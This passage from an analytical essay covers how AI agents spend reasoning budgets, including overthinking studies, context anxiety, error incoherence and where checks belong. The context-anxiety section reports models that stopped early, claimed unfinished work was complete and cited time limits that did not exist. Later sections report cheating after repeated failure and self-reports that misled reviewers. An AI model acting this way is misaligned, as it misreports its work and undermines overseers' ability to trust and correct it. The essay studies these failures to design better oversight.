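The software should also keep the best answer found so far. If a program can check answers, as with code or number puzzles, this carries almost no risk, because later thinking can't replace a solution that has passed. It would have returned the right answer for the failed puzzle traces in *ARBOR* that contained a complete, correct solution. Without such a check, the software has to rank answers some other way, such as by the model's confidence, which Hiremath and Hiremath found can be far too high.

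Finally, a model that runs out of budget should be able to report that it hasn't solved the problem. Scores that count only right answers hide the need for this. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But when Fable 5.1 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, as much as right answers did. This comparison is between two models, not two effort levels.

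How readily a model should decline to answer depends on how much damage a wrong answer would do. If a right answer is worth *G* and a wrong one does damage *L*, answering is better than declining only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). When *G* and *L* are equal, the threshold is 50%, as in Guan and colleagues' training. If a wrong answer does four times as much damage as a right one does good, the threshold is 80%. The share of separate attempts that agree is a rough estimate of the chance of being right, but it is too high when the attempts share a mistake.

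## Long deliberation in agents that act

A model answering a single question can abandon a bad line of thought before anyone relies on it, but an agent, which acts through tools over many steps, may already have acted on it by sending an email or deleting a file. An agent can also settle some doubts by running code or opening a web page instead of reasoning about what it would find. It has to divide its tokens and time among many decisions, and a poor early choice can spoil later ones.

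### One budget for many decisions

Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens for a task with ten decisions, and the task succeeds only if all ten are right. If the agent uses 10,000 tokens on each decision, each has a 95% chance of being right, so the task succeeds 60% of the time (0.95 to the 10th power). If it instead uses 55,000 tokens on the first decision, that decision's chance rises to 98%. But the other nine get 5,000 tokens each and are right only 90% of the time, so the task succeeds 38% of the time.

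Anyone who looked only at the first decision would conclude that the long thinking had helped. The weaker chess players in Howard's study had the same problem with their clocks.

An uneven split can still be the better one if some decision is much harder than the rest:

| Case | Tokens for the first decision | Tokens for each of the others | Chance the first is right | Chance for each of the others | Whole task |
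|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 10,000 | 10,000 | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| All equally hard | 55,000 | 5,000 | 98% | 90% | 38% |
| First much harder | 10,000 | 10,000 | 60% | 95% | 38% |
| First much harder | 28,000 | 8,000 | 90% | 94% | 52% |

Because the chances multiply, the agent should compare relative changes. In the second row, the first decision's chance rises by about 3% of its former value, while each of the other nine falls by about 5%. In the last row, the first decision's chance rises by half and the others fall by about 1% each.

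This calculation applies only if the agent never discovers its mistakes. If it discovers half of them in later steps, in time to repair them, the even split succeeds 78% of the time instead of 60%. The gain comes from feedback rather than extra thinking, and an agent gets feedback only by acting and looking at the result.

### Thinking instead of looking

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how agents balance reasoning against feedback on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which an agent must find and fix a fault in an existing program. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. By this definition, an agent that thinks only briefly can still overthink if it never runs the program.

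They found three patterns:

| Pattern | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Analysis paralysis | Writes longer and longer plans but carries out little of them |
| Rogue actions | After an error, issues several actions that depend on one another without waiting for any result |
| Premature disengagement | Ends the task on the strength of its own predictions, without testing them |

Analysis paralysis resembles the long middle of Kotov's story, while premature disengagement is closer to its ending, because the agent commits to something it hasn't checked. A single score for all three therefore combines two different problems, too much planning and too little testing.

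Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced that score by reading the record of each run and rating it from 0 to 10, with no information about whether the fix had worked. Four experts also rated 20 of the runs, and their ratings correlated strongly with Claude's. The study covers about 3,900 runs by 19 models.

Each extra point on the overthinking scale was associated with a drop in the share of problems solved of 7.9 percentage points among reasoning models and 15.9 among ordinary language models. These figures compare the averages of different models, and smaller models, which would probably solve fewer problems anyway, tended to have higher overthinking scores. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 on the scale and ordinary models 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper's text gives it as nearly three.

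A comparison within one model is more informative. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the problems at high effort, at a cost of $1,400 for the whole test, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. Cuadron and colleagues then made two low-effort attempts at each problem and kept the one with the lower overthinking score, which raised the share solved to 27.3%. With three attempts, it rose to 30.3%.

Picking one of the attempts at random would have solved about 21%, so the score helps identify the better of a model's attempts at the same problem. But overthinking may not have caused the worse attempts to fail, since an agent that is already confused may also stop testing. The saving is also a little smaller than it looks, because the paper's $800 figure for two attempts is exactly twice the cost of one and so leaves out the cost of running the scoring model.

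High effort also produced slightly less overthinking than low effort, with an average score of 2.43 against 2.77. (The paper calls this a 35% difference, but it is 14%.) So the study is poor evidence for having agents think less, and better evidence for having them test more. The results for o1 with a built-in format for calling tools also support more testing. With that format, o1 solved 47.7% of the problems instead of 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, because it raised o1's score on another test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

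### Whether more effort makes agents more accurate

The broadest comparison of effort levels comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. In 36 comparisons, they kept the model, benchmark and supporting software the same and changed only the amount of reasoning. More reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

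The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 runs include ties. Even without ties, a split of 21 to 15 could easily arise by chance if effort made no difference. It is fairer to conclude that more reasoning gave these agents no reliable benefit.

The amounts of reasoning were also small. The three Claude models in the comparison ran either without reasoning or at "high", which meant a budget of 4,096 tokens. Only OpenAI's o4-mini ran at both low and high effort. The result therefore has little bearing on whether an agent can think for too long, and these models are well over a year old.

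There is less evidence from 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task in its simulations. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. A better agent can evidently need less time, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol would have done better with less time. On the game-like test ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra gained far more from keeping its earlier reasoning between steps than from a higher effort setting.

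Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search 1,634 records of agent runs for particular behaviors. Agents that took explicit steps to verify a result, such as writing a test or comparing several search results, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking probably doesn't explain all of this advantage, because agents that got stuck early would seldom have had a candidate solution to verify.

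### Hurrying to finish as the context fills

An agent's context has to hold its instructions, its reasoning and the output of every tool it uses, so long tasks can fill it. In a post on designing software for long-running agents, Anthropic reports that some models wrap up their work too early when they estimate that they are near the limit. Developers call this behavior "context anxiety", and it was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

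When the company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin on Sonnet 4.5, the model took shortcuts when it believed it was near the end of its context, according to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, with precise but wrong estimates, and so gave up thinking time it could have used.

Developers have two common ways to deal with a full context. With compaction, the software summarizes the earlier work and the same agent continues. With a reset, the software clears the context and starts a fresh agent, which reads a written handover. Compaction didn't stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, so Anthropic used resets. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

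*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher's account from Redwood Research, is much less favorable. Opus 4.5 regularly stopped before finishing large tasks, often just before its context ran out, and then reported that the work was complete. Opus 4.6 did so less often and later, at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens in a context of one million. The models cited time limits that didn't exist, and if the researcher gave them a budget, they used the budget as an excuse to stop. When asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically said they hadn't.

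Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic was building applications that another agent tested by using them, whereas the Redwood researcher mostly set difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, so unfinished work can more easily go unnoticed. The Redwood account is one person's experience and includes no failure rates, while Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models looking good. Newer models may also have improved, and the researcher expected large improvements within a year.

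The researcher suspects that training causes context anxiety. If training penalizes length, or cuts off attempts that reach a limit, a model gains by finishing early whether or not the work is done. R1-Zero's training had such a limit. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but it would explain why the behavior varies so much between models.

This makes an agent's shared budget awkward to enforce. The agent can't plan its use of the budget without knowing the total, but knowing the total may prompt it to stop early. The Redwood researcher compromised by stating a larger budget than he would otherwise have chosen.

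### Random failures and consistent ones

Two agents with the same success rate may need different remedies. Suppose one agent passes the same five of ten software tests on every run, while another passes each of the ten on half of its runs. Running the second agent again may well help, but the first will fail the same five tests.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by splitting error into two parts:

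error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, so it captures consistent failure. Variance measures how much individual runs scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If a passed test counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, the two agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
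|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the same five tests every time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on the same tasks many times, usually at least 30. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks were also harder, so a second comparison split the runs on each task into a longer and a shorter half. The longer runs were again more incoherent, on both science questions and software problems.

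Accuracy was about the same in the longer and shorter halves of the runs, but the longer runs failed less predictably. When the researchers assigned larger reasoning budgets instead of waiting for long runs to occur, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long thinking doesn't itself make failures random. Runs that grow long on their own have probably hit one of many possible problems.

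Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their software measure supports this only in part. It records only which tests an agent passes, so an agent that fails the same test in 30 different ways counts as perfectly consistent.

Another objection is that "incoherence" lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may stop following an important instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier. It may fail to look up information that a single tool call would have returned. Or it may have everything it needs and still choose badly. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the instruction just before the decision and by prompting the agent to gather more information before it acts. Failures that persist after both changes would be cases of bad choice.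 If the main problem is that agents stop following earlier instructions, such failures should make up a larger share in longer runs, which would fit the pattern in the study. This prediction is plausible but untested.

Averaging removes only random error. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't average its actions this way because it can't return the world to its earlier state after each attempt. But it can draft an action several times and carry it out only if the drafts agree.

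Published success rates often don't show whether an agent fails consistently on some tasks or occasionally on all of them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on private code from real companies, with 640 runs across eight set-ups and ten tasks, enough for eight runs of each task per set-up. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs. An agent could get about that score by solving four of the ten tasks every time, or by solving every task in about three runs out of eight. A company could rely on the first kind of agent for certain jobs, but it could use the second only with a test that identifies the successful runs.

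Inconsistency can be a problem even on easy questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are random and independent. It will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. An agent that has to get ten such questions right in a row would finish only 74% of its tasks.

More thinking may not prevent such errors. For example, a model that has misread an image needs to look at it again, which an agent can often do.

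### When agents deliberate too little

The leading models still tend to stop too soon on open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that October's leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when graded by the standards Epoch applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of newer models, in which Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task.

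In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. A person would normally find the flaws in a first draft and try something else. These models may have thought for a long time before writing the draft, but they did too little to revise it afterward.

A higher effort setting might not fix this, because the models also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model that overrates its first draft may be less likely to write another, and if it does, it may fail to identify the better one.

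Long deliberation is more productive when the agent can find out whether it is right. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the scheme's key strength. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard.

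Developing and verifying the attack with several cooperating agents took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), people mainly managed the project and checked computations, and contributed little expertise in cryptography. Agents can test much of this work by calculation, so they can discard a bad idea before building on it for days. These checks can keep errors from compounding over 60 hours of reasoning.

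This is one success, and Anthropic doesn't say how many projects of similar length failed. But the project could hardly have succeeded if 60 hours of deliberation always made an agent's decisions worse. Getting the model to persist seems to have been the bigger obstacle. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' prompts, including one in which they complain that models assume a problem "is impossible to solve so they don't try".

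### Where to put checks

A check is worth making if the damage it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes caught × damage per mistake > cost of the check

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of being about to book a $600 nonrefundable flight for the wrong date, and a check would catch 90% of such mistakes. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $600 = $10.80, far more than the few cents it costs to reread the request. If the agent could cancel the booking for free, the check would be worth almost nothing. False alarms reduce the check's value, but stopping to ask a person about a correct booking usually does much less harm than making a wrong one.

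Checks matter most before actions that the agent can't undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. Benchmarks can hide the need for these checks. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, and they point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. When an action is easy to undo, the agent will often do better to act and look at the result than to keep thinking.

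The other good place for a check is after long deliberation that ends in a sudden choice. Long traces are more often wrong, so a check there is useful whether the length caused the error or the difficulty caused both. If an agent's ordinary steps are wrong 5% of the time and its steps after long deliberation are wrong 30% of the time, the same check is six times as useful after long deliberation.

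Software could look for such moments by measuring how much of the preceding reasoning concerns the action the agent finally chose. It would trigger a check if the reasoning hardly mentioned that action or if the agent had already rejected it. It would also trigger a check if a solution suddenly passed after many failures, because repeated failure can lead a model to cheat. This is still a proposal, and researchers would need to find out how often it flags good decisions, since a new idea can be right, as Kaidanov's queen move was.

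An agent is a poor judge of its own choices. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that it was much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make an agent critical of itself. The evaluator also needed tuning, because in early runs it found real faults and then reasoned that they didn't matter. The Redwood researcher found that the worker's description of what it had done often misled reviewers, and that they caught more cheating when told which kind to look for.

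A reviewer should therefore examine the work itself, as Anthropic's evaluator did by clicking through the finished application. If the agent struggled for a long time, it also makes sense to show the reviewer the task and the proposed action without the failed attempts. Removing failed lines of reasoning improved R1's later answers, though nobody seems to have tested this with an agent's reviewer.

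Checking everything would waste the budget that the decisions share. In one comparison, Anthropic's system with a planner and an evaluator cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but the single agent's application didn't work. With the more capable Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the model already did reliably. The Redwood researcher found that a very thorough exit checklist made Opus 4.6 perform worse overall, because the model spent too long going through the steps unproductively.

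Saving earlier versions is an easier safeguard. An Anthropic engineer who had agents revise website designs over 5 to 15 rounds regularly preferred a middle version to the final one. If the software stores each version, a reviewer can go back to the better one.
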